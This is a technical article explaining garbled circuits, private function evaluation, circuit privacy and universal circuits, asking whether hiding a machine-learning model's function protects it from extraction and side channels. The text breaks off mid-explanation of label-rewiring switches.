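# Hiding the Function in Secure Computation: Does Concealing a Program Protect a Model from Extraction and Side Channels?

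## Secure computation, garbled circuits and the two threats to a model

Secure computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from data they keep secret from one another. For example, a firm may have trained a classifier to judge from a patient's test values whether the patient should see a specialist. Hospitals want to use the classifier but do not want to give their patients' records to an outside company. The firm does not want to send out the classifier, because any hospital could then copy it. With secure computation, a hospital can get the classifier's judgement on its own patient without the firm learning anything about the patient.

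The firm in this example is the function owner, whose function is to stay secret, and the hospital is the input owner, which supplies the data. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) lists this arrangement among the standard uses of the field and calls it oblivious model inference. The firm's private input is the model, the hospital's is the test case, and only the hospital sees the prediction.

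### What the protocol promises

Andrew Yao posed the problem of secure computation in the early 1980s with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. In general, one party holds x, the other holds y, and they want to compute f(x, y) without either learning more than its own input and the output imply.

Cryptographers define "no more than" precisely by comparing the protocol with an imaginary world in which both parties give their inputs to a fully trusted third party, who computes f and returns the result. A real protocol is secure if a program given only the attacker's own input and output could convincingly imitate everything the attacker sees during the protocol, because the real messages then gave the attacker no new information. Evans and colleagues define what the attacker sees as its private input, its random choices and the messages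 it received.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker behaves. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but then studies the messages to try to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may send any messages it likes. Semi-honest security is not trivial to achieve, and stronger protocols build on it, though Evans and colleagues acknowledge that it seems weak. It also suits some real situations, such as when a party behaves honestly now but its stored records might be stolen later.

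*Foundations of Garbled Circuits* (Hoang, 2013) states the standard secure computation problem with private inputs and public functions. The function is public partly because the parties have to agree on what they are computing. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the bidders can inspect the function and check that the highest bid wins. The evaluator, the party whose machine carries out the computation, also has to know which operation feeds which.

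Some functions are themselves worth hiding. Kolesnikov and Schneider (2008), in *Improved Garbled Circuit*, mention airport no-fly checks and credit evaluation as examples. Secure computation with a secret function is called private function evaluation (PFE). The classifier firm can hide part of its function without PFE by making the general layout of the calculation public and supplying the learned numbers as its private input.

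### Garbling one AND gate

The best-known technique for two-party secure computation is the garbled circuit. Yao presented it only in talks. Hoang recounts that the two papers usually cited for it, from 1982 and 1986, do not contain the construction. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave the first written account in 1987, and Beaver, Micali and Rogaway named it in 1990.

A circuit is a function written as logic gates joined by wires, where each wire carries a 0 or a 1. One party, the garbler, encrypts the circuit, and the other, the evaluator, computes on the encrypted version. Here the firm garbles and the hospital evaluates. In a small example, the classifier is a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The firm's secret bit is a = 1, the hospital's is b = 0, and together they compute c = a AND b.

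The firm first draws two random strings, called wire labels, for each of the three wires. Each label is typically 128 bits long. A0 stands for 0 on wire a and A1 stands for 1, and the labels B0, B1, C0 and C1 do the same for wires b and c. A label looks random, and only the firm, as the garbler, knows which value it stands for.

Next the firm encrypts the gate's truth table. For each of the four input combinations it takes the correct output label and locks it with the two matching input labels. In the version that Evans and colleagues give, each row is

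H(A ‖ B ‖ i) ⊕ C

where H is a cryptographic hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, i is the number of the gate, and ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The firm then has to put the rows in an order that does not betray their meaning. It attaches a random pointer bit to each label, with opposite bits on the two labels of the same wire, and sorts the rows by those bits. Suppose A1 and B0 happen to get pointer 0, and A0 and B1 pointer 1. The firm's own copy of the table then looks like this:

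| Position of the row | Labels that open it | Label inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| 0, 1 | A1 and B1 | C1 |
| 1, 0 | A0 and B0 | C0 |
| 1, 1 | A0 and B1 | C0 |

The hospital receives only the four encrypted rows, in that order.

To open a row, the hospital needs one label for each input wire. The firm sends A1, since the string does not show what it stands for. For wire b, the hospital needs B0 but cannot ask for it without revealing its bit. The firm cannot send both labels, because the hospital could then open two rows.

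Oblivious transfer solves this problem. It is a protocol in which a sender holds two strings and a receiver chooses one to obtain. The receiver learns nothing about the other string, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. A simple version uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can open it. The hospital makes one genuine key pair and picks a second public key at random, for which it has no secret key. It sends both public keys, with the genuine one first because b = 0. The firm encrypts B0 under the first key and B1 under the second, and the hospital can open only the first. This version protects the firm only if the hospital follows the protocol. A malicious hospital could make two genuine key pairs and read both labels without the firm noticing.

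The hospital now holds A1 and B0. Both carry pointer 0, so it takes the row at position 0, 0, computes H(A1 ‖ B0 ‖ i) and XORs the result with the row to get C0. It cannot decrypt the other three rows. Anyone who could decrypt all four would see that three hold the same label, and could work out from this which labels stand for 1. In a larger circuit, the hospital would use C0 as a key for the next gate and continue to the end without learning any intermediate value.

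The firm supplies a decoding table, which maps labels back to bits, only for the output wires. The hospital looks up C0 and reads 0. With b = 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of a, so the hospital has learned nothing about a. If it had entered b = 1, the output would have equalled a and revealed the firm's secret. No protocol can prevent this, because the firm agreed to give the hospital the output.

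### Free-XOR, and why every run needs a new circuit

Real circuits are large. Evans and colleagues describe software that gets through millions of gates a second and circuits with hundreds of billions of them, so the cost of one gate counts for a lot. Kolesnikov and Schneider found a way to handle XOR gates with no encrypted table at all. The garbler draws one secret string, the global offset Δ, and makes the two labels of every wire in the circuit differ by exactly that string:

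A1 = A0 ⊕ Δ,  B1 = B0 ⊕ Δ,  C1 = C0 ⊕ Δ

For an XOR gate, the garbler sets C0 = A0 ⊕ B0. The evaluator XORs the two labels it holds to get the correct output label. If both inputs are 1, it computes A0 ⊕ Δ ⊕ B0 ⊕ Δ. The two offsets cancel, leaving C0, which is correct because 1 XOR 1 is 0. If exactly one input is 1, one Δ remains and the result is C1. AND gates still need a table, which later work cut from four rows to two. Kolesnikov, Mohassel and Rosulek (2014) report in *FleXOR* that most implementations of Yao's approach use free-XOR.

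This saving makes the secrecy of the whole circuit depend on Δ. An evaluator normally holds one label per wire. If it knew Δ, it could compute the other label of every wire, open all four rows of an ordinary AND gate and find the row whose output differs from the rest. That row belongs to the inputs 1 and 1, so the evaluator would learn what the labels mean, including those that carry the garbler's private input, which in the classifier case is the model. Kolesnikov and Schneider acknowledge that an adversary who breaks one table and learns the offset can decrypt all the others, but they call the effect on security very slight. That seems fair for an adversary who has only the tables, since breaking even one means guessing a long random string. But the garbler's machine uses Δ repeatedly, which makes it an obvious target for anyone able to measure that machine.

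It also makes reusing a garbled circuit insecure. Suppose the hospital has eight input bits and the firm sends the same garbled circuit twice. If the hospital enters eight zeros the first time and eight ones the second, it holds both labels of each of its input wires and can run the circuit on all 256 possible inputs without asking the firm again. With free-XOR, changing a single input bit between the runs is enough, because the two labels of that wire XOR to Δ.

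With Yao's method, the garbler draws new labels and sends new tables for every run. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2012) observe in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* that every garbled circuit construction known until then lost its security when used on a second input. They built the first reusable garbled circuit from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute one particular function of encrypted data.

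### A neural network as a function

A neural network is a function too, only a long one. Suppose the firm's classifier takes two test values, x₁ and x₂, and passes them to two intermediate units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1)
score = h₁ + 4h₂ − 2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A positive score means the patient should see a specialist. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the first unit gives 5. The second gives −1 before ReLU, which changes it to 0. The score is 5 + 0 − 2 = 3, so the verdict is yes.

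The network's architecture is the layout of this calculation: two inputs, two ReLU units, one output, and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers produced by training. There are nine here, counting the added constants, one of which is zero. Engineers often call the constants biases, but for secrecy they belong with the weights. ReLU also makes such networks piecewise linear. As long as h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the whole network computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 2. When −x₁ + x₂ + 1 becomes positive, a different linear formula applies.

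Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025), in *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, ran a network of about this size, with three inputs and two layers, as a garbled circuit. They scaled up the decimal numbers, for instance by 1,000, and stored them as whole numbers, which logic gates can add and multiply. The server garbled the circuit and entered the weights as its private input, and the client evaluated the circuit without seeing the weights. However, the client received a sequence of tables and instructions for using them, which revealed features of the architecture such as the number of layers. This might not matter much to the firm in the opening example unless its real advantage lay in an unusual architecture.

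Homomorphic encryption, the main alternative to garbled circuits, lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without decrypting them. The input owner sends encrypted data, and the function owner runs the model on it and returns an encrypted answer that only the input owner can decrypt. The function owner is now the evaluator and sends the input owner neither the weights nor a circuit.

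For the small network, Cheerla and colleagues measured a running time of 0.24 milliseconds without protection, about 161 times as long with garbled circuits and more than 20,000 times as long with homomorphic encryption. The gap between garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption would narrow with repeated use, because most of the homomorphic time went into a set-up of about 4.8 seconds and the client can reuse its keys. The garbled version has to send several megabytes of new material for every prediction. Both parties ran on one computer, so the times leave out almost all the delay of a real network.

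### Two threats and three sources

Neither method gives the client a readable copy of the weights. An attacker can still target the model in other ways, and researchers have studied two of these extensively. Model extraction means rebuilding a model, exactly or approximately, from its answers to queries. The hospital performs the smallest possible extraction when it enters b = 1 into the AND gate and reads the firm's bit from the output. A side channel is information that leaks through the physical or system behaviour of a computer, such as the time it takes, the power it draws, the radiation it emits or the memory addresses it accesses. For example, if a program skipped the multiplication by 4 whenever h₂ was off, an observer might be able to work out from the running time which of the two plain formulas applied to the input. Researchers call one recorded measurement of one run a trace.

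An attacker can learn about a function from its description, its answers or the physical machine that runs it. The description is anything that sets out how the function computes, such as the file of weights, the circuit, or the tables and wiring that a garbler sends. An attacker may well combine these sources, for example by taking the architecture from the visible wiring and the weights from the answers.

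The two methods spread this material differently between the parties:

| | Garbled circuit | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Input owner | Function owner |
| What the input owner receives of the description | Encrypted tables and their wiring | Nothing beyond the encrypted answer |
| Who reads the answers | Input owner | Input owner |
| Machine that handles the weights in the clear | Garbler's | Function owner's |
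| Machine that handles them in encrypted form | Evaluator's | None |

The formal definition of security covers the first source but largely leaves out the other two. It compares the real protocol with a world in which the trusted third party hands over the output, so it permits whatever the input owner can deduce from that output. Evans and colleagues therefore list inference from the revealed output among the problems that users must solve outside the protocol. The attacker's view consists of inputs, random choices and messages, so the definition does not cover measurements of the garbler's power consumption.

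A claim that hiding a function also stops extraction or side channels needs a mechanism by which the hidden description changes the model's answers or what the machine gives off. It is hard to see how hiding the function would change the answers, because a correct protocol returns what the unprotected model would have returned, apart from some rounding and approximation. For side channels, there is a candidate mechanism. The evaluator of a garbled circuit handles random labels in place of real values, and the labels are new in every run, so measuring its device may reveal little about the weights. The garbler's device lacks this protection because it holds the mapping from labels to values.

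## What it means to keep a function secret from its evaluator

In private function evaluation (PFE), one party holds an input x, another holds a function f, and one or both of them learn f(x) and nothing else. Katz and Malka, in *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity*, mention several reasons for hiding f. The function may be classified, or revealing it may create a security hole. Sometimes everyone knows the function but the circuit that computes it is proprietary.

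"Nothing else" cannot be quite literal, because the parties have to agree on a few facts about f before they can run a protocol. *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler*, by Liu, Wang and Yiu, describes the usual form of PFE as hiding everything about the function except an upper bound on its size and the lengths of its input and output. Many practical schemes reveal more, so a useful definition must let each scheme specify exactly what it reveals. Mihir Bellare, Viet Tung Hoang and Phillip Rogaway gave such a definition for garbled circuits, and Hoang's dissertation contains the full account.

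### The definition

A garbling scheme consists of five algorithms, (Gb, En, Ev, De, ev):

- Gb garbles. It takes a function f, written out as a string such as a list of gates, and a security parameter k, which governs the length of the labels. It produces a garbled function F, an encoding key e and a decoding key d.
- En uses e to turn the input x into a garbled input X.
- Ev runs F on X and produces a garbled output Y.
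- De uses d to turn Y into the final output y.
- ev computes f(x) in the ordinary way, without encryption. The scheme is correct if y always equals ev(f, x).

In the AND-gate example, F was the four encrypted rows, e the list of input labels, X the pair A1 and B0, Y the label C0, and d the decoding table. The firm's private input was the bit a = 1. In PFE it has none, because its secret is part of f. Here the firm would garble the function "1 AND b", and the hospital would supply b.

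Hoang adds a rule that e and d may depend on f only through its size and its input and output lengths. Otherwise a scheme could meet the correctness condition without garbling anything, by using f itself as the encoding key, computing f(x) during encoding and leaving F empty.

The side-information function Φ specifies what the scheme may reveal. The string Φ(f) must include at least the numbers of input and output bits and the length of f's description. Privacy then means that someone who holds F, X and d learns nothing beyond y and Φ(f).

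Hoang makes this precise with a game. An attacker chooses a function f and an input x, and a referee secretly flips a coin. On heads, the referee garbles f and x honestly and hands over (F, X, d). On tails, an algorithm called the simulator makes up a triple (F, X, d) from k, y and Φ(f) alone. The attacker then has to guess the coin. Its advantage is

2 · Pr[the guess is correct] − 1

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The scheme is private over Φ if, for every efficient attacker, there is an efficient simulator that keeps the advantage negligible. Negligible means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or any other fixed power of 1/k as k grows.

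The simulator is the imitating program from the general definition of security, and it has no access to f. If even an attacker who chose f cannot distinguish the simulator's output from a genuine garbled circuit, then the genuine circuit reveals nothing about f beyond y and Φ(f).

If the scheme may reveal the circuit's wiring, Hoang's simulator forges a circuit by keeping that wiring, making every inner gate output 0 whatever its inputs, and making each output gate always produce the right bit of y. It then sets the input to all zeros and garbles the circuit honestly. The forged circuit ignores its input, but the evaluator opens only one row of each gate and sees one random-looking label inside, just as it would with the genuine circuit. If the scheme may reveal only the circuit's size, the simulator also invents the wiring by connecting every gate to the first two input wires.

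Hoang also gives a version of the definition without a simulator. The attacker submits two pairs, (f₀, x₀) and (f₁, x₁), with the same side information and the same output, receives a garbling of one of them and has to tell which it is. The two versions are equivalent for circuits that reveal their size, their wiring or the position of their XOR gates. They differ when the side information Φ(f) is f itself. If f is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, nobody can find two different inputs with the same output. The attacker therefore cannot submit two different pairs, and even a scheme that published x would pass this test, a defect the simulation version does not have.

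In both versions, the attacker chooses f and x before it sees the garbled circuit F. Hoang warns that standard schemes are proven secure only for this case. If the evaluator receives the garbled circuit first and chooses its input afterwards, the scheme needs a stronger guarantee, called adaptive security.

### Size, wiring and gate types

Suppose the hospital enters three bits about a patient. The first, x₁, is 1 if a test value is high, x₂ is 1 if the patient is over 60, and x₃ is 1 if the patient has had an earlier episode. The firm's secret is one of four referral rules, each with two gates:

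- Rule A: (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃
- Rule B: (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃
- Rule C: (x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃
- Rule D: x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

For a younger patient with a high test value and an earlier episode, the input is 1, 0, 1 and all four rules output 1. Whether the hospital can tell from the garbled circuit which rule the firm used depends on Φ. Hoang defines four side-information functions for circuits:

| Side information | What the evaluator may learn | Rules that must look the same as A |
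|---|---|---|
| Φsize | Numbers of inputs, outputs and gates | B, C and D |
| Φtopo | These numbers and the wiring | B and C |
| Φxor | These numbers, the wiring and which gates are XOR | B |
| Φcirc | The whole circuit | None |

Φcirc gives ordinary secure computation, in which only x needs protection. PFE in the usual sense requires Φsize.

Plain four-row garbling is private over Φtopo. Every gate comes with four random-looking rows whatever its type, so the hospital cannot tell an AND from an OR or an XOR. But the hospital needs the wiring to know which labels to use at each gate, so it sees that x₁ and x₂ meet in the first gate and that x₃ joins later, which rules out D. In a larger circuit, the wiring would also show if the classifier ignored one of the patient's values.

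Free-XOR reveals more, because XOR gates have no table and the evaluator has to know where they are. It is therefore private only over Φxor, and the hospital can now distinguish C from A. Other optimizations have a similar effect. The half-gates technique, which needs only two rows per gate, works only for gates with an odd number of 1s in their truth table, such as AND and OR, so it cannot disguise an XOR gate, which has two.

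A garbler can hide the gate types without going back to four rows. In *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, Rosulek and Roy garble an AND gate with 1.5κ + 5 bits, where κ is the length of a label, and XOR gates add no bits. In a second version of their scheme, every gate takes 1.5κ + 10 bits and the evaluator cannot tell its type. With 128-bit labels, an AND gate grows only from 197 bits to 202, but an XOR gate grows from zero to 202. In a circuit with three XOR gates for every AND gate, hiding all the types therefore makes the garbled circuit about four times as large. To limit this, Rosulek and Roy let the garbler mark each XOR gate as public or private, and only the private ones add to the circuit's size.

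None of these choices affects what the hospital can learn from the output. If it enters 0, 0, 1, rule A outputs 1 and the other three output 0, so this answer identifies A among the four even under Φsize. Eight runs, one for each input, would give it the complete truth table of any rule on three bits. The simulator receives y because hiding the function does not hide what the output reveals.

### Hiding the wiring and the size

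To get from Φtopo to Φsize, the function owner can garble a universal circuit, a fixed public circuit that takes another circuit's description as input and runs it. *Reducing Garbled Circuit Size While Preserving Circuit Gate* mentions this as the way to turn Yao's method into PFE. The evaluator still sees the wiring, but it is the same for every f up to a certain size. *How to Hide Circuits in MPC* (Mohassel and Sadeghian, 2013) instead handles the topology and the gate types separately, with one subprotocol for the wiring and another that evaluates a single gate of hidden type. It also extends PFE to many parties, where one holds the circuit and each contributes a private input.

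Some functions are more natural to write as a program that reads and writes memory than as a circuit, but then there is more to hide. *Multi-party Private Function Evaluation for RAM* lists the memory access pattern, the executed instructions, and the machine's state, including its registers and the program counter that marks the current instruction.

Even Φsize reveals the number of gates, from which a competitor might infer roughly how elaborate a model is. Padding can hide the true number. In Katz and Malka's protocol, the parties agree on an upper bound, and the function owner fills its circuit up to that bound with dummy gates whose outputs lead nowhere. It can pad the circuit's outputs in the same way, using dummy outputs with a constant value. The amount of work then depends on the bound, so a circuit of one million gates padded to four million takes as much work as a genuine circuit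 of four million. This padding also requires hidden wiring, because an evaluator who could see the wiring would notice the gates that lead nowhere and leave them out of its count.

Adding oblivious transfer to a garbling scheme gives a PFE protocol, as in the AND-gate example. Hoang proves that this protocol hides f up to the same Φ as the garbling scheme, provided both parties are semi-honest. The proof needs a simulator for each party. The first is given x, y and Φ(f) and must reproduce everything the input owner sees. The second is given f and the length of x and must reproduce everything the function owner sees.

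### Hiding only part of a function

Systems that run neural networks under encryption commonly hide less than PFE. *SOTERIA* (Aggarwal, Carlson et al., 2020) describes a typical arrangement, in which both parties know the architecture and the circuit, while the weights and the client's data remain private. This is weight privacy, which needs only ordinary secure computation. In the terms of the definition, Φ(f) is the complete architecture. The paper also states that it does not aim to stop attacks that reconstruct the weights from the model's predictions.

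When engineers remove gates to shrink a circuit, information about the weights can become part of the architecture. SOTERIA trains networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A connection with weight 0 does nothing, and leaving it out makes the circuit smaller. But both parties know the circuit, so omitting those connections would reveal to the client where the zeros are. The function owner would have to keep the useless connections to hide the zeros.

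Paus, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009) proposed a more general compromise in *Practical Secure Evaluation of Semi-Private Functions*. The evaluator of a semi-private function f knows which class f belongs to, but not which member of the class it is. They assemble such functions from blocks, each of which the function owner can privately program with one function from a given class. In their credit-checking example, a customer may know in outline how a bank evaluates an application without knowing the bank's rules.

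FLUENT, a newer tool that Günther, Schmidt and colleagues present in the paper of that name, lets a developer make this choice while programming by marking each part of a program as private or public. In one of their examples, a private block compares a number with a threshold, and a public block adds 1 to a counter. The evaluator sees that the counter depends on some hidden block with 32 input bits and one output bit. The developer must also mark loops in private blocks so that the tool unrolls them into a fixed number of repeated steps, because otherwise the evaluator could tell that the block contains a loop.

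Hiding only part of a function can avoid much of the overhead of hiding all of it. Günther and colleagues measured an overhead of 51 to 68 times for hiding basic and arithmetic operations and 129 times for hiding a SHA-256 computation. A car insurance tariff ran 7.7 times faster when they hid only its critical parts than when they hid all of it. But the developer has to judge correctly which parts are safe to reveal. The public parts narrow down what the private parts can be, so a client needs fewer answers to work them out. A client who guesses that the hidden block is a comparison can find its 32-bit threshold in about 32 queries by halving the range each time.

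### Circuit privacy and functional encryption

In homomorphic encryption, the owner of the function f is usually the evaluator, so it must hide f from the input owner, who holds the secret key. The encrypted answer may contain traces of the computation that produced it. Döttling and Dujmovic (2022), in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, point out that the standard security of homomorphic encryption protects the data but does very little to protect the function. The only protection for f is that the ciphertext does not grow with the circuit, which limits how much the ciphertext can reveal about f.

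The missing property is circuit privacy, which requires the returned ciphertext to encrypt f(x) and reveal nothing else about f. No deterministic computation can achieve this. Suppose the hospital suspects that the firm is using one of ten published models. It could run all ten on its own encrypted record and check which result matches the firm's answer bit for bit. The function owner therefore has to randomise the result. The ciphertexts also contain small random errors that grow during the computation, and the holder of the secret key can examine them. Craig Gentry, who constructed the first fully homomorphic scheme, proposed hiding these errors by adding much larger fresh ones. This works but typically requires weaker parameters, a drawback that later methods largely avoid.

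*Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) defines the property against a semi-honest attacker who holds every key, including the secret one. If the function owner evaluates f or another function f′ on the same encrypted x, the two results must be statistically indistinguishable:

Eval(cₓ, f) ≈ Eval(cₓ, f′)

Here cₓ is the encryption of x. This can hold only when f(x) = f′(x), because the attacker can decrypt both results. Like the definition for garbled circuits, circuit privacy therefore makes an exception for the output.

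A malicious input owner might send a malformed key or ciphertext so that the function owner's reply reveals more than f(x). In *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE* (2014), Ostrovsky, Paskin and Paskin constructed the first fully homomorphic scheme that withstands this attack. Döttling and Dujmovic found a more direct construction. In its basic step, the function owner masks two messages with keys derived from two random strings, and the input owner should be able to recover only one message. The function owner compresses the ciphertext that carries the chosen string until it is too short to determine both strings, so at least one message stays hidden however the input owner formed its key. They use a form of garbling to extend this from a choice between two messages to arbitrary circuits.

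In functional encryption, an authority with a master secret key issues keys for particular functions. The evaluator, who holds the key for a function f, can use it on an encryption of a message m to learn f(m), but nothing else about m. Ordinary functional encryption protects the message but may let the key reveal f. In function-hiding functional encryption, the key must also reveal nothing about f beyond its values on the encrypted messages the evaluator has.

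How much function hiding protects f depends on who can encrypt. If encryption uses a public key, the holder of the function's key can encrypt any message and learn the value of f on it. Function hiding therefore gives a stronger guarantee when encryption also requires a secret key. Even then, one function key works on any number of messages, whereas Yao's garbled circuit is safe for only one input.

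### When the hidden function returns the input

Hiding f also prevents the input owner from checking what the protocol computes. Katz and Malka note that if the function owner learns the output and may choose any function, it can choose f(x) = x and obtain the entire secret input. They call PFE meaningless in practice under those conditions. The protocol would still satisfy its definition of security, because the function owner would learn only the output.

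One solution is to give y only to the input owner. If f(x) = x, the hospital then gets back its own patient record, and the firm learns nothing. Katz and Malka can change their protocol in this way without adding overhead. In their design, the input owner garbles and the function owner evaluates. If the input owner keeps the meaning of the output labels to itself, the function owner gets a label it cannot decode and sends it back. Hoang calls the corresponding property of a garbling scheme obliviousness, meaning that an evaluator who holds F and X but not d learns nothing about f or x beyond Φ(f), and does not learn y. Whoever holds d and receives the garbled output still learns y.

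This does not help when the function owner needs the result, as a bank does when checking a customer's credit. The parties can then agree on a class of permitted functions. Katz and Malka call this C-PFE, where C is the class, and their protocol restricts only the input length, the output length and the number of gates. They argue that the input keeps meaningful privacy if the output is much shorter than the input. A one-bit output can reveal at most one bit about x, but the function owner chooses which bit. With f(x) = x₃ it would learn whether the patient has had an earlier episode, and with a different hidden function in the next run it could learn something else about the same patient.

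A public architecture may seem to rule out such functions, but it does not necessarily do so. The two-unit network from the opening example has a harmless-looking layout, yet the firm could choose its weights as follows:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
score = h₁ + 1000h₂

If the test values are whole numbers from 0 to 999, anyone who sees the score can recover both values from it. For example, values of 3 and 1 give a score of 1003. Releasing only whether the score is positive would reduce the leak to one bit, so limiting the output is more effective here than publishing the layout.

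Cryptographic proofs can also help, depending on what they prove. Liu and colleagues use one to protect the input owner against a malicious function owner. Their circuits use only NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, so the wiring alone determines the function. The function owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that each gate input in the hidden circuit comes from an existing wire. This convinces the input owner that the statement is true without revealing which wire each input comes from.

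The proof prevents the function owner from supplying malformed wiring, but it does not exclude a circuit for f(x) = x, which is well formed. Feeding a bit into both inputs of a NAND gate inverts it, and a second NAND gate restores it, so two gates per bit are enough to return the whole input. To rule out such a circuit, the function owner would have to prove something about what the circuit computes, for instance that it is the same circuit an auditor trusted by both sides has examined.

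## How a circuit or a compiled program is hidden

The most common way to hide a whole circuit is to make it an input to a public machine that can run any program up to a certain size. The function owner enters its program as a private input, the input owner enters its data, and the two run the machine under an ordinary secure computation protocol.

The public machine can be a universal circuit, which has room for every gate of the hidden circuit at once, or a processor, which runs the same small circuit at every step. Two other methods need no public machine and instead secretly rearrange the wire labels of a garbled circuit.

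### Valiant's universal circuit

Leslie Valiant described the first efficient universal circuit in 1976. It takes the ordinary input x and a string of programming bits p. For every function f within the size limit, there is a string p such that

UC(x, p) = f(x)

The circuit has two kinds of parts, universal gates and universal switches. A universal gate has two data inputs and four programming bits. The bits are the gate's truth table, giving its outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. With the bits 0001 the gate computes AND, with 0111 it computes OR, and with 0110 it computes XOR. A universal switch has two inputs, two outputs and one programming bit. If the bit is 0, the two values go straight through, and if it is 1, they are swapped.

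One switch and two universal gates are enough for the four referral rules from the previous section. The switch either leaves x₁ and x₃ where they are or swaps them. The first gate receives x₂ and the value in the place of x₁, and the second gate receives the first gate's output and the value in the place of x₃. Nine programming bits then select the rule:

| Rule | Switch | First gate | Second gate |
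|---|---|---|---|
| A: (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ | 0 | 0001 | 0111 |
| B: (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ | 0 | 0111 | 0001 |
| C: (x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃ | 0 | 0110 | 0001 |
| D: x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) | 1 | 0111 | 0001 |

Rules B and D have different wiring, but here they differ only in the switch bit. The firm enters all nine bits as private input, so the hospital can no longer rule out D from the wiring.

This small machine cannot send x₂ to the second gate, so it does not cover all circuits with two gates. A universal circuit needs enough switches for every possible wiring. An obvious design, which lets each gate input connect to any earlier wire, takes about n² switches for n gates, or a trillion for a million gates.

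Valiant's design needs far fewer because it is recursive. He places the inputs, gates and outputs of the hidden circuit in a row, in the order of computation. Every wire of the hidden circuit must become a path through a fixed network of switches, and no two paths may use the same connection. Suppose first that each point in the row has at most one incoming and one outgoing wire. Valiant groups neighbouring points into pairs, so each pair has at most two incoming and two outgoing wires. He then divides the wires into two sets so that, within each set, a pair has at most one incoming and one outgoing wire. A network of half the size can route each set. The full network therefore consists of two half-size networks, each built in the same way, and a few switches around each pair.

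The network has about log₂ n levels, each with about 2.5n switches. Real gates have two inputs, so Valiant lays two such networks side by side, which gives about 5n log₂ n switches. He also gave a more complicated version that lowers the constant from 5 to 4.75. In both versions a wire may feed at most two gates. To send a value to more places, the function owner adds copy gates, which can roughly double the number of gates.

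A universal circuit that can simulate any circuit of n gates must have size at least on the order of n log n. Each gate input may come from any of about n wires, so specifying which one takes about log₂ n bits. Specifying every input therefore takes at least on the order of n log n programming bits, and the universal circuit needs an input for each bit.

The constant factor in the size of universal circuits can still be reduced. Holz (2019) wrote in *A Systematic Comparison of HE-based Private Function Evaluation Protocols* that universal circuits had reached their theoretical lower bound, but that bound applied only to Valiant's construction. In *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* (2021), Hanlin Liu, Yu Yu and colleagues changed the construction and reduced the size to 3n log₂ n.

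For a circuit of a thousand gates, log₂ n is about 10, so hiding the circuit increases its size to 3n log₂ n, or about 30,000 gates, which is 30 times the original. For a million gates, the logarithm is about 20 and the total is about 60 million, or 60 times the original. These figures include only the leading term, and the smaller terms can matter. With a constant of 5 instead of 3, the leading term gives 50,000 and 100 million, but a closer formula gives about 34,000 and 84 million if the circuit needs no copy gates and has few inputs and outputs.

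With free-XOR, a switch needs only one garbled table. It computes e = (in₁ XOR in₂) AND c, where c is its programming bit, and then XORs e with each input. This swaps the inputs if c is 1 and leaves them unchanged if c is 0. Each table has two 128-bit rows, or 32 bytes, so the 60 million switches take about 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 32 megabytes for a million AND gates in a public circuit.

The gap is wider for circuits with many XOR gates, which add no data to an open circuit but add as much as any other gate to a universal circuit. If three quarters of the million gates are XOR, the open circuit takes 8 megabytes and the hidden one still takes 1.9 gigabytes, about 240 times as much.

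*A Practical Universal Circuit Construction and Secure Evaluation of Private Functions* (Kolesnikov and Schneider, 2008) uses a simpler design and gives the first implementation of PFE with universal circuits. The construction splits the hidden circuit into an upper and a lower half and runs each on a universal block of half the size. A selection block between them can send any output of the upper half to any input of the lower half. The selection blocks add a second logarithmic factor, so the size grows as 1.5n log₂² n.

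They estimated that their circuit was up to 50% smaller than Valiant's for hidden circuits below about 5,000 gates. They considered larger hidden circuits impractical, since a universal circuit for 5,000 gates already has about a million gates. But they overestimated the size of Valiant's circuit by a factor of two to four, partly because they did not yet count XOR gates as free. With the corrected count, Valiant's circuit is smaller than theirs from a few hundred gates upwards for functions with few inputs and outputs. The first working implementation of Valiant's design, in 2016, could run the encryption standards AES and DES as hidden functions but ran out of memory on SHA-256.

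### Rewiring the labels with switches

A list of every gate input's source fully describes a circuit's wiring. In the list for rule A, the first gate takes x₁ and x₂, and the second takes the first gate's output and x₃. A universal circuit applies this list to the data during the computation. Mohassel and Sadeghian apply it to the wire labels beforehand, so the garbled circuit contains only the gates of f.

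The hospital, which owns the input, now does the garbling, and the firm evaluates. The hospital draws a pair of labels for every circuit input and every gate output. To garble a gate, it also needs labels for the gate's two inputs, but it must not learn which wires lead to them. The parties therefore send the labels through a network of switches whose settings only the firm knows.

At a single switch, the hospital has two labels, L and M, and hides them with random masks r and s. The firm holds L ⊕ r and M ⊕ s. The hospital draws new masks r′ and s′ for the two outputs and prepares two pairs of strings:

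- to go straight through: r ⊕ r′ and s ⊕ s′
- to cross over: s ⊕ r′ and r ⊕ s′

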